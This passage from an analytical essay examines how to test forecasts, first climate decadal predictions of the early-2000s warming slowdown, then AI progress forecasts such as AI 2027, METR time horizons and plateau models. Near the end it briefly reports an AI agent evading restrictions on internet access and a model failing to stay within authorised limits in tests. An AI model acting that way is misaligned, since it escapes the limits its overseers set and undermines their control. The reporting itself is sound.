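To test the prediction from 2000, the researcher averages the other three errors and gets a drift of −0.30. Subtracting this drift from the prediction gives 18.50, which is 0.10 too warm. If she also includes the error from 2000, the drift is −0.275 and the corrected prediction is only 0.075 too warm. The error looks a quarter smaller because the correction used the outcome being predicted. With n start dates, including each prediction's own error multiplies its corrected error by (n − 1)/n, so the effect shrinks as n grows. WCRP recommends leaving out the prediction being corrected.

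Even with that precaution, correcting the 1980 prediction still uses the errors from 1990 and 2000, which nobody knew in 1980. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, call any correction "unfair" if it uses observations from after the forecast began.

Risbey and colleagues tested several corrections on climate models' forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from 1999 to 2016, and compared the models with a simple statistical formula. When they corrected the models using only earlier data, some did about as well as the formula and others did a bit worse. When they used the average of the test period itself, all the models did about as well as the formula, so this unfair correction hid the weakness of the worst models. They conclude that many hindcasts probably overstate the skill a real forecaster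 could achieve.

A single average correction also works poorly if the drift changes over the decades. Kim (2012) found that most models exaggerated the warming from 1960 to 2010, so subtracting their average error left the early predictions too cold and the late ones too warm. This makes it harder for the models to predict the slowdown, because it pushes their predictions for the 2000s upwards.

Some groups try to prevent the drift. If the Pacific is 0.4 °C warmer than usual, they start the model with its Pacific 0.4 °C above the model's usual temperature. This keeps the model near its preferred climate, but the model can have features such as the Gulf Stream in places where the observed departures do not fit. *Decadal climate prediction* (Meehl, Goddard and colleagues, 2014), a review of the field, found neither approach clearly better.

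### Predictions that started in the slowdown

Guemas, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective prediction of the global warming slowdown in the past decade*, applied the method to the EC-Earth model, starting it every November from 1960 to 2011. They compared these runs with runs of the same model that had the same forcings but did not start from an observed state.

For start dates from 2001 to 2005, the initialised predictions of sea-surface temperature had a root mean squared error of 0.027 K over the first three years and 0.052 K over years three to five (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). The uninitialised runs had an error of 0.100 K. With those runs as the reference forecast, the initialised predictions have skill scores of about 0.93 for the first period and 0.73 for the second.

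These scores rest on little data. The five predictions for the first three years together cover only seven years, enough for just two separate three-year periods. Guemas and colleagues also calculated the drift from all the start dates in their reference period, including those they were testing, but this cannot explain the result. Their reference period had 37 start dates for the first year of the predictions, so even if all five tested predictions had the same error, including them would have reduced it by only about 14%, whereas the initialised error for years three to five was 48% smaller than the uninitialised one.

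A better objection is that the slowdown had already begun by November 2001. When temperatures stop rising, a forecast of "no change" does very well, and so would a model that simply stayed near its starting temperature. Guemas and colleagues therefore looked at how temperature changed during each prediction. The initialised runs reproduced the observed slight cooling of the sea surface better than the others, but underestimated it. This suggests that the model did more than hold its starting temperature.

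They also checked where the heat went. In the reanalysis, the ocean took up more heat around 2002 than at any other time in the record. Most of it went into the top 700 metres, below the well-mixed surface layer. The tropical Pacific accounted for 42% of the upper ocean's heat uptake at the peak, the tropical Atlantic for 25% and the North Atlantic for 16%. Heat uptake in the initialised predictions also peaked then, about 50% higher than in the uninitialised runs but still lower than in the reanalysis. The initialised predictions reproduced the size of the Pacific's share, but too early, and did not reproduce the North Atlantic's share at all.

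Getting part of the mechanism right is better evidence than the temperature score alone, because a model could match a flat temperature line for many reasons. But Guemas and colleagues could explain only how the slowdown began, not why it lasted until the end of the decade.

They also concluded that changes in forcing played a negligible part in the onset, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both sets of runs used the same forcings, so comparing them shows the effect of the starting state but can't reveal an error in the forcings. The researchers did compare the planet's heat gain in the model with satellite measurements, and the two agreed within the measurement error. But that error is 0.4 to 0.5 watts per square metre, and the heat gain was only 0.5 to 1, so a modest change in forcing could have gone unnoticed.

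### Could anyone have predicted it in the 1990s?

A prediction that starts before the slowdown is a harder test. Meehl and colleagues imagined going back to the 1990s with the models and computers of 2014. They used 16 models to predict how average conditions three to seven years after each start date would differ from those of the previous 15 years. They compared these predictions with a persistence forecast, in which conditions stay as they were over the previous five years.

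They began with what a forecaster could have checked in the early 1990s. Using start dates from 1960 to 1987, and correcting the drift only with observations up to 1990, they found that the models predicted global temperature better than persistence in 18 of 28 periods. This is modest evidence, because a method with no advantage would do at least as well about 9% of the time even if the periods were independent, and they overlap heavily. The models did better on the spatial pattern of ocean temperatures, which 25 of the 28 predictions matched more closely than chance would explain.

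Their best result for the slowdown is a prediction that started in 1996, when the IPO was still positive. The models predicted that the tropical Pacific would be cool from 1998 to 2002, and it was. The correlation between the predicted and observed maps was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and random patterns exceed 0.41 only 5% of the time. Persistence fails here because it keeps the Pacific warm. This prediction therefore avoids the objection to the predictions from 2001 to 2005, that a model could succeed by changing very little.

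However, for this prediction the researchers corrected the drift with observations from 1960 to 2011. Those observations included the slowdown itself, which no forecaster in 1996 could have used. Their strict test ended before the period they wanted to predict. A fair version would correct the 1996 prediction using only observations available in 1996.

A forecaster in 1996 would also have had a reason to distrust the method. Its predictions of Pacific temperatures lost their skill for the six start dates from 1986 to 1991. By January 1996 she could have checked the first four, the last of which covered 1991 to 1995, and she would have seen four failures in a row just before the prediction that succeeded. Meehl and colleagues suggest that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo may have caused the failures, and they admit that the changes in skill would have been difficult to anticipate. They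 say they are not arguing for a regular forecasting service, and they warn about false alarms.

UCAR's article makes a more confident claim in its subheading, "Today's tools would have foreseen warming slowdown". *Initialized decadal prediction for transition to positive phase of the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation* (Meehl, Hu and Teng, 2016) reports that one of the models, CCSM4, when initialised from 1996, predicted a warming trend of 0.30 °C a decade for 1996 to 2005. The trend was 0.39 without initialisation and 0.24 in the observations. The initialised prediction was clearly better, but somebody who read it in 1996 would still have expected rapid warming, only less rapid than in the standard projection, and would hardly have called it a forecast of a pause.

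A prediction from 2002, when the slowdown was under way, gave warming of 0.20 °C a decade for the following ten years. The change was again in the right direction, but the predicted rate was still well above the 0.08 °C a decade that Meehl and colleagues give for 2001 to 2014.

### Few cases and a disputed event

Nobody used this method to predict the slowdown in advance. Researchers chose the lead times, the reference period and the regions of ocean after they knew what had happened. They also used models and ocean reconstructions that did not exist in 1996. They did not necessarily tune anything to get the right answer, and Meehl and colleagues got a similar result for the 1990s with a different reference period. But a person trying in 2013 to predict a known event could stop looking for improvements once the prediction worked.

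More start dates would normally help rule out luck, but one a year since 1960 gives only about fifty, and neighbouring dates share most of the same ocean conditions and outcomes. The IPO changed phase only twice between 1960 and the testing of the predictions, in the 1970s and the late 1990s. Meehl and colleagues say in their review that nobody has settled how many independent starting states a reliable test needs.

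Gangstø, Weigel and colleagues (2013) show how much of the apparent skill can come from the long-term trend. In their hindcasts, the correlation between predicted and observed global temperature was 0.7 to 0.9 at every lead time. After they removed the trend, global predictions still had clear skill in the first year, and predictions for some regions did at longer lead times. They concluded that they had too little data to say whether decadal predictions can forecast natural variation.

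The model may also have predicted a cool Pacific for the wrong reason. In *Initialization Shock in CCSM4 Decadal Prediction Experiments*, Teng, Meehl and colleagues (2017) examined how that model behaves just after it starts. In predictions started between 1955 and 1970, part of the tropical Pacific warmed by about 2 °C too much within two or three years. Several predictions started around 2000 had a cold jump of similar size. Correcting for the average error cannot remove an error that is warm for some start dates and cold for others.

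A fault in the wind data that researchers had used to reconstruct the ocean probably caused the early warm jumps. The earlier starting states had too much heat below the surface, and it rose once the model ran freely. A first set of predictions made with other wind data had no large jump.

The errors happen to run from warm to cold over the decades. In the 1990s they pushed the predicted Pacific towards the cool state that followed, so Teng and colleagues warn that the errors could have added artificial skill. In the early years they pushed the other way and probably made the predictions worse. The 2014 study averaged 16 models, so a fault in CCSM4 cannot explain the whole result. However, another model that used the same wind data had a similar problem. Two of the researchers who had reported the success also published this weakness, which is to their credit.

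Researchers also disputed whether the slowdown was real. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues argued that biases in the temperature measurements might have created some or all of it. Meehl and colleagues used Karl's corrected record in their 2016 paper, and it showed a trend of 0.08 °C a decade for 2001 to 2014. The older record, which Meehl had used two years before, showed less than 0.04 °C a decade for 2000 to 2013. The periods differ by a year, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. Meehl's earlier paper used the term "hiatus", which the 2016 paper replaced with "slowdown".

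Whether warming slowed depends partly on the comparison. Warming of 0.08 °C a decade is slow compared with the average projection. It is harder to show that the long-term trend had changed, because a strong El Niño or La Niña near the start or end of a 14-year period can greatly alter the trend. This dispute affects the initialised predictions less than it may seem. Their more impressive result was predicting the Pacific's change of phase, and maps of ocean temperature show the cooler Pacific whether or not global warming paused. But a model praised for matching an almost flat temperature trend would deserve less credit for that match if the true trend was steeper.

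### Predictions made in advance

In *CMIP5 multi-model hindcasts for the mid-1970s shift and early 2000s hiatus*, Meehl and Teng also used 30-year predictions starting in 2006 to estimate future warming. They found about 16% less warming for 2016 to 2035 than in the standard projections. An earlier paper, *Case studies for initialized decadal hindcasts and predictions for the Pacific region* (2012), had found less warming for the same period with a single model.

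The starting state probably caused little of this difference, because the period from 2016 to 2035 begins ten years after the start date. Meehl and colleagues write in their review that the starting state may help for about the first five years, after which any skill comes from the forcings. *Uncertainty in near-term global surface warming linked to tropical Pacific climate variability* reports that starting runs from a known phase of the IPO reduces the spread between them for only the first few years. Meehl and Teng say that part of the difference comes from the drift correction, which also removes some of the models' tendency to warm too fast. They had to assume that the drift stopped changing after ten years. Their prediction therefore largely tests whether the models' past excess warming would continue.

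The period has nine years left, so nobody can score the prediction yet. The temperatures so far don't suggest unusually slow warming. In 2013 the IPCC expected the average for 2016 to 2035 to be 0.3 to 0.7 °C above the average for 1986 to 2005. It set this range lower than the standard projections, partly because of initialised predictions. In NASA's temperature record, the years 2016 to 2024 were about 0.6 °C above that baseline. If warming continues at 0.2 °C a decade, the full period will average about 0.7 °C above it, at the top of the IPCC's range.

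That would be weak evidence against the lower predictions. If the standard projection were 0.7 °C, a 16% reduction would be about 0.11 °C, and natural variation can change a single year by that much. A fair test would also have to correct for any difference between assumed and actual forcings, as in the check of older climate projections.

The period covered by Meehl and colleagues' 2016 prediction has ended. They started the climate model CCSM4 from conditions observed in January 2013, and it predicted that the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation (IPO) would turn positive and that warming would speed up. They reasoned that heat had been building up in the western tropical Pacific for about 15 years, so even a moderate El Niño could trigger the change. Fitting a straight line to NASA's yearly average temperatures gives the observed trend to compare with the prediction.

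| Trend for 2013 to 2022 | °C per decade |
|---|---|
| Initialised prediction | 0.22 ± 0.13 |
| Without initialisation | 0.14 ± 0.12 |
| Observed | about 0.18 |

Warming sped up after the slowdown, as the researchers had predicted. But the initialised prediction was about 0.04 °C a decade too high and the uninitialised one about 0.04 °C a decade too low, so starting from the observed state did not clearly improve accuracy. The outcome fell well within both predicted ranges, which cover one standard deviation either side. A simple forecast of 0.2 °C a decade, made without considering the Pacific, would have been closer than either prediction.

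This was only partly a prediction in advance, because the paper came out in June 2016. The forecast started in 2013 so that its first years could be compared with observations, and the strong El Niño that developed in 2015 was already known. That event raised temperatures early in the period. The tropical Pacific then turned cool again for three winters from 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change to the positive phase. The prediction for 2015 to 2019 may have been right, but the mechanism is less well supported than the temperature trend.

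Meehl had made a looser forecast in UCAR's article of September 2014, saying there were signs that the hiatus "could end in the next few years". Global temperature reached new records in 2015 and 2016. The forecast was right in an ordinary sense, but with "could" and "the next few years" in it, few outcomes could have proved it wrong. According to the same article, the UK Met Office issues a forecast for the coming decade every January. A series like that is the best evidence for judging initialised prediction.

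### A starting state for AI

AI development also has slow processes that partly determine what can happen next. Data centres take years to build, and a developer may train and test a model for months before the public sees it. A forecast based on released models leaves these out, much as the standard projections left out the heat in the Pacific. This is true even if the forecast starts from the last observed value, as the ones for technology costs do.

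Suppose the largest operating data centre uses 1 gigawatt of power, and that figure has doubled every year. The trend predicts 4 gigawatts in two years. If the largest site under construction will use 2.5 gigawatts, and a new site takes three years to build, the forecaster should expect much less than 4. She can also copy the drift correction. If past sites opened six months late on average, she can add six months to each new site's announced opening date. To test this rule on an old site, she should leave that site out of the average, and preferably also any site that opened after the forecast date.

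Information about current training runs could help with forecasts a few months ahead. Someone who knows that a developer has nearly finished training a model with ten times the usual computation has good reason to expect a strong release. Usually only the developer's staff know this part of the starting state, and they are the least likely to publish it. Outsiders would have to infer it from power contracts, satellite images and company statements.

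Knowing the starting state helps more with forecasting computing power than with forecasting what AI can do. A climate model calculates how heat moves using physical laws that were the same in 1996 as they are now. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting test scores from a finished data centre. A forecaster would have to rely on a fitted relationship between computation and performance, which a new training method could change. If it did, even a perfect list of construction sites would give a poor forecast of what AI can do, though it would still give a good forecast of computing power.

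Unlike the ocean, companies can also change their plans after reading a forecast. A developer may cancel a site because money has run out, or stop a training run because a model behaves dangerously. The usefulness of the starting state therefore depends on how hard it is to change course. A forecaster can probably learn more from a half-built data centre than from an announced one, and may learn less from a training run that can be stopped overnight than from either.

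Such a method would be difficult to test on the past. Climate scientists could start their models in about fifty years, but the rapid growth of AI data centres is recent, and a few companies own most of the large sites. A hindcast from 2022 would also need a list of the projects that outsiders knew about in 2022. Lists compiled today include sites that were secret then and leave out plans that companies quietly dropped, so using them would give the method better information about the starting state than any outsider had.

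## Telling a slowdown in AI progress from a failed forecast

If AI progress falls short of a forecast, the forecaster may have misunderstood how AI improves. But a forecast can also miss for reasons that have little to do with the method, as the climate projections did when the Pacific turned cool. A tester has to look for such reasons before blaming the method, but shouldn't accept every excuse.

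### Four explanations for a shortfall

Suppose a forecaster expects an index of AI ability to rise by 10 points in a year because she assumes that training compute will grow fourfold and that each doubling will add 5 points. The index rises by only 6.

Compute may have grown less than she assumed. She can check this with a conditional evaluation, by putting the measured growth into her rule. If compute grew by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, her rule gives 6 points and the shortfall disappears. If compute did grow fourfold, she needs another explanation.

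Chance and release dates also affect the measured growth rate, because companies release only a few leading models a year. METR's 50% time horizon doubled 2.4 times in the 310 days between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the end of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 36 days later, which brought the total to 3.6 doublings in 346 days. Moving the end date by five weeks raises the growth rate by a third. The best test for bad timing is to wait. If one release was a month late, progress stays about a month behind the forecast, but if the forecast growth rate was too high, the gap keeps widening.

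The benchmark may also be close to its ceiling. If so, newer models that score barely higher on it should still show improvement on a harder one. Flawed tests may have created such a ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, although later models scored well above the best result of 2025.

A wrong forecasting model is the most likely explanation if the inputs grew as assumed, several measures with room to rise all fell short, and the gap kept widening. More than one explanation can also apply. Slow growth in compute might account for two of the four missing points and a wrong forecasting model for the other two, so a forecaster who stops looking after finding one cause could miss the other.

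### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In their scenario, AI takes over programming at a fictional company early in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, follows within months. They included enough numbers for people to check the forecast. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, did so in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, using results up to the end of 2025.

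The grading uses a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matches the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI was worth that much by October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure ran at about 2 ÷ 6, or a third, of the scenario's pace.

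| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Valuation of $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench result was among the most disappointing. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and models had since gained only 2.5 of the 13 points that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected.

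Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After nine months, AI had therefore reached roughly the point that the scenario reaches after 5.9 months, at the end of September 2025. In the scenario, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence happens during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

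This calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. But the graded period contains ordinary progress, and the disputed part, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, comes later, so a forecast could be entirely right about 2025 and still be wrong about 2027.

A score below 1 also does not mean that progress was slower than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The scenario reaches this point in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while mid-2030 is 63 months after publication. If the whole difference came from a constant slower pace, his median would imply a multiplier of 23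 ÷ 63, or 0.37. A pace of 0.65 was slower than the scenario's but much faster than the pace his median implied.

Slow growth in compute explains little of the shortfall, because the AI Futures Project judged that compute had grown mostly as predicted. One possible exception was the largest training run, which the group thought had not grown much since GPT-4.5. Release timing may explain more. When a reader asked whether including Opus 4.6 would have changed the result, the group answered that it probably would not have changed it much, though nobody yet knew the model's time horizon. METR later estimated that Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5.

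*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside review, was more favorable. It put progress "roughly one month behind the scenario" and judged that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. At least one clearly had not, since no model had reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then. A pace of 65% implies a delay of about three months by the end of the year. The growing delay suggests a slower trend rather than just one late release, but the evidence is weak because the two graders used different standards.

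### Which average and which curve

The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. It averaged the predictions within categories such as compute and revenue, then combined the categories. The different ways of doing this gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher figure because seven of them concern compute. If those seven averaged 95% of the predicted pace, the other eight would need to average only about 58% for the overall mean to be 75%. The group prefers to weight by category because it is much less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much compute there will be. This is sensible, and the choice made its own forecast look worse. Still, publishing the weights along with the forecast removes any suspicion that they were chosen to suit the result.

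The time horizon was harder to grade because the group had published a graph with a mistake in it. The 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, which made the forecast about 50% too fast. However, the forecast was almost exactly right when judged by a corrected curve from the same April 2025 model, with growth at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. Someone who relied on the graph in 2025 expected faster progress than occurred, and 0.66 measures how badly the graph misled them. The corrected curve is a better test of the model behind the forecast, but using it required more decisions after the fact. The group chose a central path from the many model runs that reach superhuman programming in March 2027, and adjusted the comparison for METR's new set of tasks. Even a published, numerical forecast may therefore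 have to be reconstructed before anyone can grade it. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing the curve as a table of numbers, with the program that produced it.

### A starting value that changed

The low score for AI software R&D uplift has a different cause. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, so a value of 2 means the work goes twice as fast. After publishing the scenario, the group concluded that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

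In an invented example, a forecaster believes that uplift is 1.3 and predicts that it will reach 1.5 by the end of the year. She later learns that it was 1.1 when she made the forecast, and that it reached 1.3 by the end of the year.

| Starting value used | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Revised estimate, 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

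The forecaster got the growth rate right, but AI is a year behind the level she predicted. A multiplier is a poor way to describe this delay, because a delay caused by a wrong starting point doesn't have to grow over time.

The original estimate was too high partly because METR had not yet published its trial, in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project wrote to a reader that the grading was therefore "arguably" too harsh on the forecast. But the starting value was part of the forecast, and correcting it only when that improves the score would be another way to excuse misses.

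Small differences in uplift can move a forecast by years. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed a simple model in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift for programming was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once uplift reached 20. This gives

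months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

With an uplift of 2, the wait is 21 months, until about May 2028. But estimates of the uplift ranged from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the same doubling time, the wait ends in September 2027 if the uplift is 4 and in April 2030 if it is 1.04. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, partly because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part in the study.

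### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In July 2026 the group added a note to its grading that raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged.

Each figure is an average since April 2025, so it doesn't show how fast AI was moving at the time. A pace of 65% means AI had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and a pace of 75% means it had covered 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. If both figures are right, AI covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of 87%.

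Part of that increase may come from changes in the grading. The August version left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping the poor SWE-bench result raises the average, while dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, may lower it. The group also began to grade uplift separately for public models and models that companies use internally. Applying the February method to the August data would show how much had changed in the world.

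The largest error in August was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey used to measure this showed no increase, but Lifland and colleagues felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. A reader replied that this impression probably came from the kind of people they meet. Another suggestion was to leave public attention out, since it doesn't directly affect how fast AI improves. That may be right, but forecasters have little reason to question a measure on which they scored well.

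In the newest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount that the scenario reaches only five months later. On this measure, AI had moved from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

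Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

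Progress that is faster than forecast needs the same checks as a shortfall. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

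Release dates matter here as well. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. That is a good reason to include them, but a forecaster who sees only public results cannot repeat the check.

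METR also warned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would make ordinary progress look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't judge how serious these problems are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

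Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside two other companies, OpenAI and Google. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the scenario's time horizons are more than 100 times too long. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues had forecast horizons on tasks like METR's, and Naam acknowledges that they expected real work to be harder. His data therefore do not show that their forecast was wrong as stated, but they do suggest that AI could match it and still be much less useful for research than readers would expect.

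The choice of tasks can also mislead in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that 50% time horizons seem to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. The earlier expectation was four times. The paper estimates that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's. That gap is much smaller than Naam's, though Naam uses an 80% success rate. These results differ too much for a single pace multiplier to represent them.

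### Testing a forecast of a plateau

People who predict a slowdown should face the same tests. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and first fitted an S-shaped curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

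Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set how fast and when the curve rises. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and growth slows after that. Ge and colleagues estimated that the curve reached this point on 6 June 2025.

That date gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August. If the curve passes between those values in June, its ceiling is twice as high, between 188 and 276 minutes, or about three to four and a half hours.

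Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already exceeded this ceiling with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint, and METR later estimated its horizon at 12 hours on the new tasks. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, so the simple curve failed almost immediately.

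Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with separate S-curves for a model's basic abilities and its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × basic ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

They estimated that basic ability grew fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. Because the model multiplies the two, progress in reasoning can keep their product rising after basic ability levels off. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

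Results from before July cannot show which of the two forecasts is right about a plateau. Opus 4.6 was far above the exponential trend, so it should also have been far above a curve that stayed close to that trend. The forecasts separate after July, but by then METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. If METR's figures stopped rising now, the 16-hour limit of its tasks might be the reason. Anthropic's internal index, which METR examined up to October, rose faster than before. It is a different measure and covers only one company, but it shows no sign of a plateau.

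The original evidence for the plateau was that the simple S-curve fitted known data well, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 25 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 150 minutes instead of 160 adds 100 despite being only 6% too low. Measuring errors in minutes therefore favours a curve that closely follows the newest few models.

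Another of their results shows that these scores are weak evidence about the shape of growth. They fitted a version of the two-part model with exponential curves in place of S-curves, and its error was 2,875. This version includes a plain exponential as a special case, since one can set γ₂ close to zero. If they had fitted both to minimise the same error, the more flexible model's error could not have been noticeably higher than the plain exponential's 340. The difference must come largely from how they fitted the curves.

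Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves on the data used to fit them, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the comparison is unfair. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. The later results are evidence against their curves but not against this broader point, because any exponential trend can end even if the earlier data show no sign of it.

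Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. In the simplified case they analyse, growth on a logarithmic scale slows each time one of the curves flattens. An acceleration like the one Epoch AI found needs something new, such as the arrival of reasoning models. They therefore predict a plateau unless another major breakthrough happens. Without a definition of "breakthrough", somebody could use this condition to explain away any amount of further progress.

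### When companies slow down on purpose

In 2026 AI companies sometimes slowed their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. That month Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

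A pause in training can delay the predicted ability itself, while a shelved release leaves the developer with a model that the public cannot use. GPT-6.1 Astra could count towards a forecast about the best model in existence, but not one about the best public model. Many older forecasts do not specify which kind of model counts.

By a rough calculation, a short pause can explain only a small shortfall from a forecast. If all progress stops for two weeks in a year, AI makes 50 weeks of the forecast progress in 52 weeks, or 96% of the forecast pace. Progress would have to stop completely for about 18 weeks to reduce the pace to 65%. The effect could be larger if a short pause made a company miss its turn on a computing cluster, or smaller if researchers used the time for other work. A pause at one company also has little effect on the world's best score if a rival is about to release a stronger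 model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic while the company's chief executive was calling for slower progress.

The AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed they did not. Since August 2026, the project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes future forecasts clearer, but it is still unclear how to score the old ones.

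Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a long pause before the end of 2027. She gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by then without a pause and a 10% chance with one. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If a pause occurs and the milestone does not arrive, her overall forecast gets a Brier score of 0.35, while her 80% forecast is not scored because it assumed no pause. The overall forecast is more useful to someone planning for 2027 because it includes the chance that companies or governments will intervene, while the 80% forecast is a better guide to what would happen without intervention.

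But a conditional forecast is easy to abuse if the forecaster decides afterwards what counts as a pause. If she makes ten forecasts of 80% and five come true, her average Brier score is 0.34, worse than if she had answered 50% every time. She then looks for pauses that would excuse the five failures. With so many companies involved, she can usually find a delayed release or a suspended training run, and she discards four. Five of the remaining six forecasts came true, or 83%, so she now looks well calibrated, and her average Brier score falls to 0.14.

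A forecaster who cancels her failed forecasts because of a pause should at least apply the same rule to her successful ones. If a pause cancels a forecast that a milestone would arrive in time, it should also cancel a sceptic's forecast that the milestone would not. Otherwise the sceptic gets credit for a delay that had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task.

A precise definition of a pause would prevent most of this. For example, a pause could count only if companies with more than half of the leading developers' computing power stopped training their strongest models for at least eight weeks. A tester could then extend the deadline by the length of the pause instead of discarding the forecast. An independent judge should use public evidence to decide whether the condition was met, since a company can pause or resume training without telling anyone.

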